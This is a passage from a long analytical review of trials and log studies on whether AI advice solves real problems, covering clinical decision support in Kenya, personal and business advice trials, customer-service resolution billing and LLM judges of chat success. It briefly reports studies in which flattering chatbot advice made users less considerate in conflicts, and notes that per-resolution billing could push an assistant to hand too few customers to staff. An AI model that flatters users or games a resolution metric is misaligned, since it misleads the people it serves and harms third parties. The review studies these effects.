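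The 13% fall in treatment errors is the effect of the tool and coaching together. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool, recognised those who used it well and told each one how they compared with their colleagues. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see a much smaller fall. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the doctors' ratings were blind.

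Clinicians also spent longer on visits with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, 3.4 extra minutes per visit would add up to more than an hour, and other patients might have to wait longer.

### The later randomised trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used treatment failure within 14 days as its main outcome. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. The trial involved 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics, 52 of whom had AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned every patient on days 3 and 14, called daily if nobody answered, and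 lost touch with only 90. Kenyan family doctors then judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). This corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range, 13 fewer to 1 more).

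The adjustment probably changed the sign of the estimate because the two groups drew on different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's. If failure is more common at some clinics, the crude percentages partly reflect which clinics the patients attended. Adjustment is the right approach here, but an estimate that changes sign after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

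The notes clearly improved, as in the earlier study. Reviewers compared 2,000 visits, and clinicians with AI Consult had 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Some of this improvement may be only in the notes, because clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into them. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group got the right decision about antibiotics, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

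Much of the tool's advice also went unused. Reviewers considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Like the people in the Oxford-led trial, trained staff failed to use good advice on their screens, though less often.

### Invented patients and assisted clinicians

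The Oxford-led trial and the Penda studies leave different parts of the question open:

| | Oxford-led trial | Penda studies |
|---|---|---|
| Person using the AI | Member of the public | Clinical officer |
| Patient | Invented | Real |
| Who describes the symptoms to the model | Someone without medical training | A clinician who has examined the patient |
| Comparison | People's usual sources | The same clinics' care without the tool |
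| Main outcome | Right service and relevant condition | Errors in the notes; recovery after 8 or 14 days |

The Oxford-led trial isolates the chatbot's effect on a person's decision, but it can't show whether a wrong decision would have mattered. Somebody with a cold who books a GP appointment will still recover, while somebody with bleeding on the brain who lies down in a dark room may die, yet each counts as one wrong answer in the trial. The Penda studies measured what happened to people, but only after a clinician had filtered the advice. None of these studies tracked whether ill people who used a chatbot on their own recovered.

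### How many patients a trial needs when most recover

A trial that did so would have to be large. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If a share *p₁* of patients do badly without the help and *p₂* with it, the standard approximation is:

Patients in each group = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

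Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The standard sample-size formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 patients in each group. Because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, each extra patient adds less information, so the researchers multiplied the total by 1.5. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raised the total to about 7,700, and they aimed for 9,000.

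Without the allowances for clustering and lost patients, the same formula gives these numbers for other outcomes:

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment error in the notes (Korom and colleagues) | 57% | 49% | About 750 |
| Treatment failure, as planned | 2.0% | 1.0% | About 2,300 |
| Treatment failure, smaller fall | 2.0% | 1.5% | About 10,800 |
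| Not better after eight days (Korom and colleagues) | 4.3% | 3.8% | About 24,400 |
| Admission to hospital or death (Agweyu and colleagues) | 0.37% | 0.30% | Over 100,000 |

A trial needs more patients when few of them do badly, because help can then prevent only a few bad outcomes, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of that small difference. Follow-up calls in the first Penda study reached 7,919 and 7,333 patients in its two groups, about a third of the number needed in each to detect such a difference.

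A small effect can still be worth having. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients would mean 2,000 fewer a year. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $8 for each failure prevented, not counting the software, the coaching and the clinicians' time. The outcomes that matter most, such as deaths, are rare. One patient died in each group of the first study, and reviewers thought that clinicians might have prevented both deaths if they had seen and followed the tool's red alerts. Clinicians in the comparison group could not see the alerts because the tool ran silently.

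Trials need fewer participants if they recruit people who are less likely to recover on their own. If 20% of patients did badly without AI help and 10% did badly with it, about 200 in each group would be enough. But the result would apply only to patients who were that ill, and most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have something milder.

Researchers could also analyse only the visits in which the AI flags a problem. Suppose the tool raises a red alert in 40% of visits, 3% of the patients in those visits do badly without its help, and only those visits benefit from it. A fall in bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5% across all visits would then mean a fall from 3.0% to 1.75% in visits with alerts. Detecting that fall takes about 2,300 patients with alerts in each group, so each group needs 5,800 visits instead of 10,800. Researchers can identify the matching visits in the comparison group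 by running the tool there without showing clinicians its alerts. However, clinicians at Penda learned to avoid alerts, and the share of visits that started with a red one fell from 45% to 35%. The remaining visits with alerts would then no longer match those in the comparison group. Alerts based only on what a patient reports on arrival would allow a fairer comparison, because the clinician has less influence over them.

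Another option is to count days of illness or days off work instead of asking whether people recovered. A patient who gets better in three days instead of six has benefited, but at day 14 the two results look the same. (Trials of personal advice, covered next, ask about well-being on a scale for a similar reason. A later section works out the sample for a population study.)

A longer follow-up would reveal benefits that take more than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited AI Consult with helping her notice a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed and began treating. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home. If she had missed it, the child might well have seemed fine on day 14, and the trial would have recorded no treatment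 failure. To count such cases, researchers would have to follow children for months or years, or have a specialist examine a sample from both groups.

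## Trials of AI advice on personal and business problems

Unlike most common illnesses, a couple's arguments and a shop's losses don't end within a set time. Trials of AI advice on these problems therefore tend to measure well-being or income on a scale, which also picks up partial improvements. But a change in someone's well-being doesn't show whether their problem is over.

### The AI Security Institute trial

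In July 2025, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies AI risks, tested AI advice on personal problems. The trial, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), involved 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions that helped them settle on one issue. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

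Eight of the nine groups discussed their issue with the model, whose instructions varied by group. For example, the model received the person's questionnaire answers in only some groups. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest, which separates the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of a friendly chat. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

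By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby group's figure suggests that "following advice" can mean something as minor as trying a board game the chatbot suggested.

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single score. One point on this score is roughly one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so there was no detectable difference.

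People who followed advice about a problem improved by 0.11 more than those who did not, but in the hobby group the gap was larger, at 0.17. People who act on suggestions may be more willing to change their lives anyway, or more likely to give the answers they think researchers want. A company with data only on its own users would have no such comparison group, and could present the 0.11 gap as evidence that its advice works.

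### What the null result can rule out

The trial makes it unlikely that one conversation about a problem raises average well-being by more than 0.04 standard deviations above a conversation about a hobby. The advice could still have resolved many problems. If it ended the problem for an extra 10 people in every 100, and each of them felt 0.3 standard deviations better as a result, the average would rise by 0.03, which is below that limit. Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made people feel better, but did not measure whether the problem was over.

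The trial also can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because it had no group without a conversation. Well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level by the follow-up, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect, but we don't know how well-being would have changed over those weeks anyway. A chat about hobbies is also an unlikely alternative to a chatbot's advice for someone with a real problem, who might instead ask a friend, search the web or do nothing.

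Averages could also hide serious harm to a few people. In each group, between 6% and 8% of participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety symptoms, or got noticeably worse. However, only about 240 people in the hobby group completed the follow-up, so chance alone could move the difference between groups by about 3 percentage points either way. Discussing a problem could therefore have made an extra 2 people in every 100 worse without the trial detecting it. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, which an ordinary chatbot might not have, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one harmful reply.

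These results come from a single short conversation with a model released in May 2024, and the participants were paid volunteers, not people who had gone looking for help. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a newer and longer trial from Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The researchers chose the topics, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. They compared a chatbot that knew nothing about the person with two personalised versions, one that remembered earlier conversations and one that had a summary of the person's survey answers. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalisation. Since everyone used a chatbot and the outcomes were mostly attitudes and behaviour towards AI, the trial doesn't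 show whether anybody's relationship improved.

Relationship advice can affect someone who never used the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. A user could feel better after such advice while their partner felt worse, and a survey of users would record only the benefit.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

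Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured financial outcomes in a trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, through Facebook adverts. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly gave 322 owners access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received links to standard business guides.

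Owners reported their revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. The researchers combined these figures into one index. They also planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had started in the weaker half of the sample with those in the stronger half:

| Group | Effect of the offer, in standard deviations | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
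|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 3–4% more |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% less |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% more |

The loss of 0.09 and the gain of 0.19 average out to a gain of only 0.05. A charity that looked only at the first row might offer the adviser to everyone because it seems cheap and harmless, and leave half of its clients poorer. These figures measure the effect of being offered the adviser, but about 85% of the owners who were offered it used it, so the effects of using it would be only slightly larger.

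The result for all owners also doesn't establish that the AI advice had no effect. Otis and colleagues noted in an early version of the paper that the interval around the estimate rules out gains of around half a standard deviation, which some workplace studies of AI had found. It doesn't rule out a gain similar to the one from human-led training, which raises small firms' profits by about 10% on average.

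The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports much the same pattern. The weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse, and the stronger ones may have done over 15% better.

### How far to trust the subgroup results

The Arizona website trial described earlier also found harm in particular groups, but it was hard to tell whether that result was due to chance. The Kenyan finding is stronger. Otis and colleagues registered three ways of splitting the sample before they analysed the results: by earlier performance, gender and use of ChatGPT. Only the split by performance showed a difference. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was about 1%, or 3% after correction for the number of tests.

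They also tested whether the treatment's effect differed between the two halves. Without such a test, researchers sometimes conclude that a treatment worked in only one group because only that group's result was statistically significant, even when the two estimates are almost the same. The effects differed by 0.27 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.48. The evidence is better for the weaker firms' loss than for the stronger firms' gain, because the interval for the gain includes zero.

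Another strength is that the researchers measured performance before assigning anyone to the adviser, so each half of the sample is itself a small randomised trial.

The reason for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. In February 2024, Otis and colleagues suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems, such as a shop close to bankruptcy. The later versions found no meaningful difference in what weaker and stronger owners asked or in the advice they received, but the two groups acted on different advice. Among weaker owners, about 53% of those with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, compared with 41% of those without it. Stronger owners with the adviser more often described specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe or finding another source of power during blackouts.

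This account is plausible, since a discount that brings in no extra customers lowers income. But the researchers didn't randomise which suggestions people followed, so they can't show that discounts caused the losses. The owners also reported their own profits. Some of the stronger owners thanked the adviser without being asked, and gratitude might have led them to overstate their results, but that would not explain why the weaker owners reported losses.

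*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials in a university course, also reviews other evidence on who gains from AI. In that evidence, AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users when its output was reliable or when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked. For example, an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer support agents helped novices most. When users had to judge which answers to accept, the gap tended to widen or people did worse. If this is right, a chatbot that fills in a standard form might help inexperienced people most, while one that offers five ways to handle a dispute might favour people who already know which are sensible.

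### Newer trials with businesses

Current models may give better advice than GPT-4, which is more than three years old. But the Kenyan results suggest that advice quality was only part of the problem, so a better model would not necessarily remove the gap between owners.

A more recent experiment by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, the last of whom also worked on the Kenyan trial, involved 515 high-growth startups. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard has published a summary. Startups that learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the comparison group. The experiment varied information about how to use AI, not access to it, and high-growth startups have little in common with small businesses such as a one-year-old poultry farm. Still, the result suggests that help with choosing where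 to use AI can matter a great deal.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) measured the quality of students' business plans rather than the performance of working businesses. Students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their final plans, compared with 60.5% for the control group. The comparison included 52 students, only 16 of them in the control group, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Better plans may lead to better businesses, but the Kenyan owners would also have looked better advised if judged only on paper.

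Three other trials should provide closer evidence. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala that gives half of the entrepreneurs a customised model to help them understand their customers. In Tanzania, a pilot with 1,200 business owners is testing voice-based training and a chatbot that people can talk to, according to IPA, a research organisation that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, in the AEA RCT Registry, lists revenue and profit as main outcomes for a course on using AI. Its control group gets nothing until the final survey, six months after the course. This comparison measures the full effect of offering the course, but owners who took it may feel more pressure to report good results than owners who received nothing.

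### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilots

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, ran two small studies of AI guidance for consumers (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, *Money Talks*, 2025).

In the pilot on definitions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained financial terms such as "annuity" in simple language, and the regulator's staff rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, misinformation, jargon and choice of example. More than 90% scored 4 or 5. The best were suitable for readers aged 9 or 10, while the original definitions needed a reading age of 14 to 16. These results are evidence that the text was accurate and easier to read, but no consumers took part, so they are not evidence that anyone understood their finances better.

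In the other pilot, people chose a savings account in a simulation. One experimental group could consult a page of questions and answers, another had the same kind of page plus a chatbot, and the last had only the chatbot. People with only the chatbot were worse at choosing the right account than either of the other groups, and adding a chatbot to the page didn't help. Scores for financial comprehension hardly differed. Yet people who had seen a chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. (A later section covers the same weakness in satisfaction ratings from chat logs.)

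The poor result may be due more to the design than to the language model. People could only pick from a list of prepared questions, and few used the chatbot much. The groups also differed in the wording and layout of the guidance, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two. A chatbot that asked about someone's savings and plans might have done better.

Even a good result would not have shown that people gained money, because the simulation made them pick an account, while in real life many leave their money where it is. Suppose a better account would earn someone with £5,000 an extra £50 a year. If a chatbot raised the share of people who chose that account by 10 percentage points, and half of those additional people then opened it, the average gain would be £2.50 per person per year (0.10 × 0.5 × £50). If none of them opened it, the gain would be zero, but the simulation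 result would be the same.

MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports computer simulations by Taha Choukhmane in which following AI advice brought simulated people's saving, spending and investing closer to what standard economic models recommend. The advice was weaker on some points, such as how to adjust spending after a change in income. The finding applies to people who follow the advice, so a study of real users would also have to measure how many do and which parts they act on.

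### Acting on advice and benefiting from it

In the AI Security Institute trial, people followed advice about their problems more often than the control group followed advice about hobbies, but felt no better. In the Kenya trial, both halves of the sample acted on the adviser's advice, which helped one half and hurt the other. The share of people who follow a chatbot's advice therefore does not show whether it helps them, and raising that share can do harm.

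Suppose a chatbot tells 100 shopkeepers to cut their prices. This would raise monthly profit by $20 for 40 of them and lower it by $20 for the other 60. The shopkeepers know something about their own customers, so those who would lose are less likely to agree. A more persuasive version of the chatbot overcomes their doubts:

| Version | Followers who gain | Followers who lose | Share who follow | Average change in profit |
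|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 15 | 50% | $4.00 more |
| More persuasive | 38 | 42 | 80% | $0.80 less |

Developers who tracked only how many people acted on an AI's advice would prefer a version whose advice more people followed, even if it didn't help them more. The AI Security Institute trial gives some reason to take this problem seriously. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher than without the information, but no higher than in the hobby group. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice.

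Asking people whether they followed the advice is an unreliable way to measure action separately, because it encourages them to say yes out of politeness. In Kenya, owners described recent changes to their business without being prompted to mention the adviser, and Otis and colleagues checked whether words from the advice appeared in these descriptions. A given word was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear if the adviser had used it, after allowing for words in the owner's own questions. Receipts, price lists or sent emails would be better evidence, though harder to collect.

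To find out why advice fails, a trial could also randomise help with choosing between suggestions. For example, an owner who buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes a profit of 20. Cutting the price to 90 halves the profit, so the owner has to sell twice as many to earn the same. Half of the owners with an adviser could get this calculation before they cut a price. If it stopped weaker firms from losing money, researchers would have good evidence that the choice of advice had caused the losses, and a way to prevent them.

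## Resolution rates drawn from chat logs and customer service records

Trials like these take months and usually involve a few thousand people at most. Companies that run AI assistants have records of millions of conversations about real problems, and some publish success rates based on them. But a conversation usually ends before the problem is resolved, so someone has to judge from the transcript whether the help worked.

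### How one company defines a resolution

Intercom, a software company, sells businesses a customer service assistant called Fin and charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer confirms that it helped ("Ok thanks" is enough) or leaves without asking for more help. It calls these confirmed and assumed resolutions.

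Suppose two customers ask a shop where their parcels are, and Intercom's Fin replies to each with the delivery policy. One finds the parcel in the porch, and the other gives up in annoyance. If neither writes back, Intercom charges the shop for both. Intercom confirms that a frustrated customer who simply leaves counts as an assumed resolution. If Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to staff, the shop pays nothing.

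Other rules make the count stricter. Fin must have given an answer, so a greeting or an ignored clarifying question doesn't count. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. But a customer who phones the shop instead would presumably still count as resolved. A customer who asks for a person also counts as resolved if the shop has set Fin to collect details first and the customer stops replying.

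*Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, describes one business's check of its own numbers. Fin took part in 40 conversations over four weeks, and Intercom marked 16 (40%) as resolved. The business found that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16, which leaves 7 out of 40, or 17.5%, although the post gives the rate as 12.5%. A complaint about 16 conversations is weak evidence about Fin in general, but any business could repeat the check.

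Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* uses a stricter definition, which requires the assistant to confirm the resolution with the customer. Intercom's reporting tool shows the assumed and confirmed rates separately, so a business can see how much of its resolution rate depends on customers' silence.

### Six measures of the same 100 chats

Customer service teams use several other measures, which companies define slightly differently. Suppose 100 customers contact the shop through its assistant. The assistant transfers 22 to staff, and 8 leave for good when it asks a clarifying question. Of the other 70 customers, 15 say the answer helped and 55 leave without saying whether it did.

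A week later, a researcher reaches all 70 people and finds that 45 have solved their problem: 13 of the 15 who said the answer helped, and 32 of the 55 who said nothing. Five of the other 25 have phoned the shop, and 20 have given up.

| Measure | What it counts | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Chats that end without a handover to staff | 78 |
| Deflection | Customers whom staff never have to deal with | 73 |
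| Resolution, under the billing rule | Customers who confirm, or who leave after an answer | 70 |
| Solved at follow-up | Customers among the 70 whose problem is over a week later | 45 |
| Confirmed resolution | Customers who say in the chat that the answer helped | 15 |
| Repeat contact | Customers who come back about the same problem within a set period, here a week | 5 |

Confirmed resolution underestimates the success rate here because most people whose problem is solved don't say so. Only 5 of the 70 people came back, so repeat contact suggests a success rate of 93%, but that is an overestimate because 20 others still had the problem and had stopped trying.

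The 45 solved problems are not all due to the assistant, because some customers would have found the answer on the shop's help pages. If staff would have solved 60 of the 70 problems, the assistant saved the shop some wages but left 15 more customers with an unsolved problem than staff would have.

Resolution rates also depend on which questions the assistant gets. In Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, Intercom points out that resolving 85% of password-reset requests is different from resolving 65% of all customer questions, and advises buyers to find out which questions a rate includes.

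### What payment per resolution rewards

Charging per resolution gives the seller of an AI assistant a reason to make its answers useful, which a flat fee per chat does not. But the seller earns the same when a customer gives up as when the assistant solves the problem, and usually earns nothing when staff solve it.

Suppose that 10 of the 55 silent customers had difficult questions, and the assistant solved only 2 of their problems. If it had handed all 10 to staff, who solved 8, the number of solved problems would have risen from 45 to 51, but the seller's income would have fallen from $69.30 to $59.40. A product team that tests small changes and keeps those that raise the resolution rate could, without meaning to, end up with an assistant that hands too few customers to staff.

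The shop might not object, because it saves £60 and the cost of staff time when a customer gives up on a refund.

A contract could instead pay for problems that a follow-up finds solved. At $1.54 for each of the 45, the seller would earn the same $69.30. It would lose $3.08 instead of $9.90 by handing over the 10 difficult questions, because it had solved only 2 of them. Following up with every customer would be expensive, but the shop could check a random sample and apply the result to the whole bill.

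### How AI companies infer success from chats

A company that runs a general chatbot usually has only the conversation to show whether it solved the user's problem, whereas a shop can look up whether a parcel arrived. Three companies have used a language model to judge success from the conversation.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's Copilot in *Working with AI*. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's data in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) covered Claude in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, including its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

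| | Copilot | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 200,000 US conversations from January to September 2024 | One message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, May 2024 to July 2025 | 1 million conversations and 1 million API records from one week in November 2025 |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What the judge sees | The conversation | The user's next message and earlier ones | The anonymised conversation, or one request and one reply for the API |
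| Question | Did the AI complete the user's task? | Did the user seem satisfied? | Did Claude complete the task successfully? |
| Check | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by type of work | Users' thumbs ratings, and human labels on 149 public conversations | A human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations; internal and synthetic data for the API |

None of these judges has information about what happened after the chat. Tomlinson and colleagues state that they have no data on the downstream effects of Copilot use.

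The checks are also limited. In the Copilot study, the types of work that the judge most often marked as complete also tended to get the most thumbs-up ratings, with a correlation above 0.75. That is good evidence that the judge can rank types of work by success rate. It is of little help in determining whether the rates themselves are accurate, because a judge that overstated every rate by 20 percentage points would produce the same correlation.

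The thumbs ratings are a doubtful standard. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that some types of user and task may attract more ratings than others, which is one reason they used a model as the judge. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientists, rated fewer than 2% of reports.

The ChatGPT measure depends on what the user writes next. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT* reports about three "good" interactions for every "bad" one in late 2024, and more than four by July 2025. This ratio leaves out interactions that the judge labelled "unknown", which presumably include most of those where the user never replied. Intercom would count many of those silent users as successes. If half of all interactions were unknown, a ratio of four to one would mean that 40% were good.

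People find these labels hard to apply too. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, human annotators' agreement on interaction quality scored only 0.13, barely better than chance and below the 0.22 of the doctors who rated the Penda notes. The ratio was highest, at over 7, for messages in which people expressed themselves, and only 2.7 for technical help. Unlike someone with a broken printer, who quickly finds out whether the advice was wrong, someone chatting about their day has no task that can fail.

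For Claude, the judge marked 67% of conversations and 49% of API records as successful. Appel and colleagues suggest that conversations succeed more often because users can clarify and correct. The judge also had only one request and one reply for each API record, so it may have marked some tasks as failures even though they succeeded a few steps later. The researchers describe their measures as directionally accurate but not exact.

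The Claude data also include the judge's rough estimate of whether each user could have done the task without Claude. For help with everyday personal matters, the judge marked 78% of tasks as successful and estimated that users could have managed 96% of them alone. For software development, the figures were 61% and 82%. The success rate was higher in the category where people needed the help less. Saving people time on tasks they could do themselves is still a benefit, but a different one from solving problems they were stuck on.

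Anthropic (2026) later found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, and presented this as evidence of learning. Some of the difference could be due to selection. Suppose Claude succeeds 80% of the time for half of new users and 50% of the time for the other half, because they bring different tasks. The average is 65%. If everyone in the second half stops using Claude, the success rate among the remaining users, who are now experienced, is 80%, even though nobody has learned anything.

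### Judges that cannot see the result

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users rated research reports that an AI system had tailored to them. Four language models with access to the same background material then tried to predict which parts the users would dislike. The models did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

*GAUGE* (2026) tested AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, so the researchers could verify whether each task had succeeded. A panel of people rated a sample of the conversations. The agents had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel found satisfactory and in 57.3% of all the conversations it rated, so the panel's satisfaction did not predict success. Ratings of clarity and perceived helpfulness were hardly better predictors.

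A language model that saw the agent's actions and the rules of the task did much better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. For a model that saw only the conversation, the figure was 32.7%. The users were simulated and the panel was not judging help with its own problems, so real customers may judge better, especially once they have checked whether a refund arrived. But the comparison suggests that a judge needs evidence from outside the chat, which for a shop's assistant could be the refund record.

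### Feeling faster and being faster

Users can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Perhaps the time seemed shorter because waiting for an AI tool and checking its work felt easier than writing code.

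The evidence of a slowdown is now old. METR ran another trial in late 2025, and its estimates suggested that AI saved time, but they were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Some developers had become unwilling to work without AI and kept certain tasks out of the trial. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial would understate its benefit. METR expects such trials to become more expensive because doing a task without AI takes more and more extra effort.

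METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The two differ because AI can lead people to do quick tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a tenant who can write one letter in an hour might use that hour to recover a £400 deposit. With a chatbot, the tenant could write three letters in the same hour and also get two £20 refunds. The tenant would be working three times as fast but recovering only 10% more money.

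Even the lower figures are open to doubt. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents each gave at least two estimates of ten times the value or more. METR could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply.

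The respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, around the time of the trial in which developers were slower with AI. The trial doesn't prove them wrong, because the people and the questions were different. METR knows of only one study that measured both perceived and actual gains for the same people, its own trial from early 2025, so the size of the overestimate with current tools is unknown.

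The error could be larger or smaller for legal or medical problems. Developers at least find out whether their code runs, but people with a legal problem often don't notice bad advice (see the section on surveys).

### What logs can do that trials cannot

Chat logs can capture failures that are too rare to appear in most trials. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a million conversations should contain about 100 examples, while a trial with 2,300 participants would most likely contain none. Logs also record how people describe problems they actually have, including what they leave out, whereas the volunteers in the Oxford-led trial had to imagine their symptoms.

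Log studies are also quick. Appel and colleagues published results two months after the conversations, whereas the Oxford-led trial appeared when the models it tested were almost two years old. A company can randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant at little cost, but it needs a good measure of the outcome to know which version is better.

### Linking chats to later outcomes

Researchers could measure resolution by following up on a random sample of chats about problems that can end, such as a dispute or an illness. A month or more later, they would ask each person whether the problem is ongoing, resolved, or abandoned, as legal needs surveys do.

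Suppose a judge marks 67% of such chats as successful. Researchers follow up 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the others, and find this:

| Judge's label | Share of all chats | Problem resolved at follow-up | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 67% | 60% | 0.67 × 60 = 40.2 points |
| Not successful | 33% | 25% | 0.33 × 25 = 8.3 points |
| All chats | 100% | | 48.5% |

The corrected resolution rate is 48.5%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. Once researchers know the rates in the third column, they can estimate, without contacting anyone, how many problems are over in the next million chats. They would have to repeat the follow-up whenever the chatbot, the judge or the mix of problems changes, because each could alter those rates.

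The correction also shows how useful the labels are. In this example, a chat marked as successful is more than twice as likely to end in a resolved problem as one that isn't, so the judge's labels are related to actual resolution. If both rates were 48.5%, the labels would not help identify which problems were resolved.

Researchers have already combined chats with other information about users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared automated labels on people's conversations with their answers to survey questions, such as whether ChatGPT had helped them cope with difficult situations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users donated 825,000 interactions, which they had obtained by using their legal right to their own data. For the ChatGPT study, researchers matched message labels with employment data inside a secure system that kept individual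 records hidden from them, as PPC Land describes. A similar system could match labels with follow-up answers without anyone reading the chats. (The next section covers consent and linkage in a full study.)

Not everyone will answer, and people whose chats were labeled "successful" may be more likely to reply. Researchers can correct for this because the company has a label for every chat, but the labels cannot correct for differences between people whose chats have the same label. As with the evicted tenants described earlier, people who still have the problem may be harder to reach. Among chats marked as successful, if 80% of the people whose problem was over replied but only 40% of the others did, a true resolution rate of 43% would look like the 60% in the table. Researchers could estimate this error by offering a random part of the sample a larger payment to reply and checking whether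 the extra people who answer report worse outcomes.

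## How to design a population study of AI help

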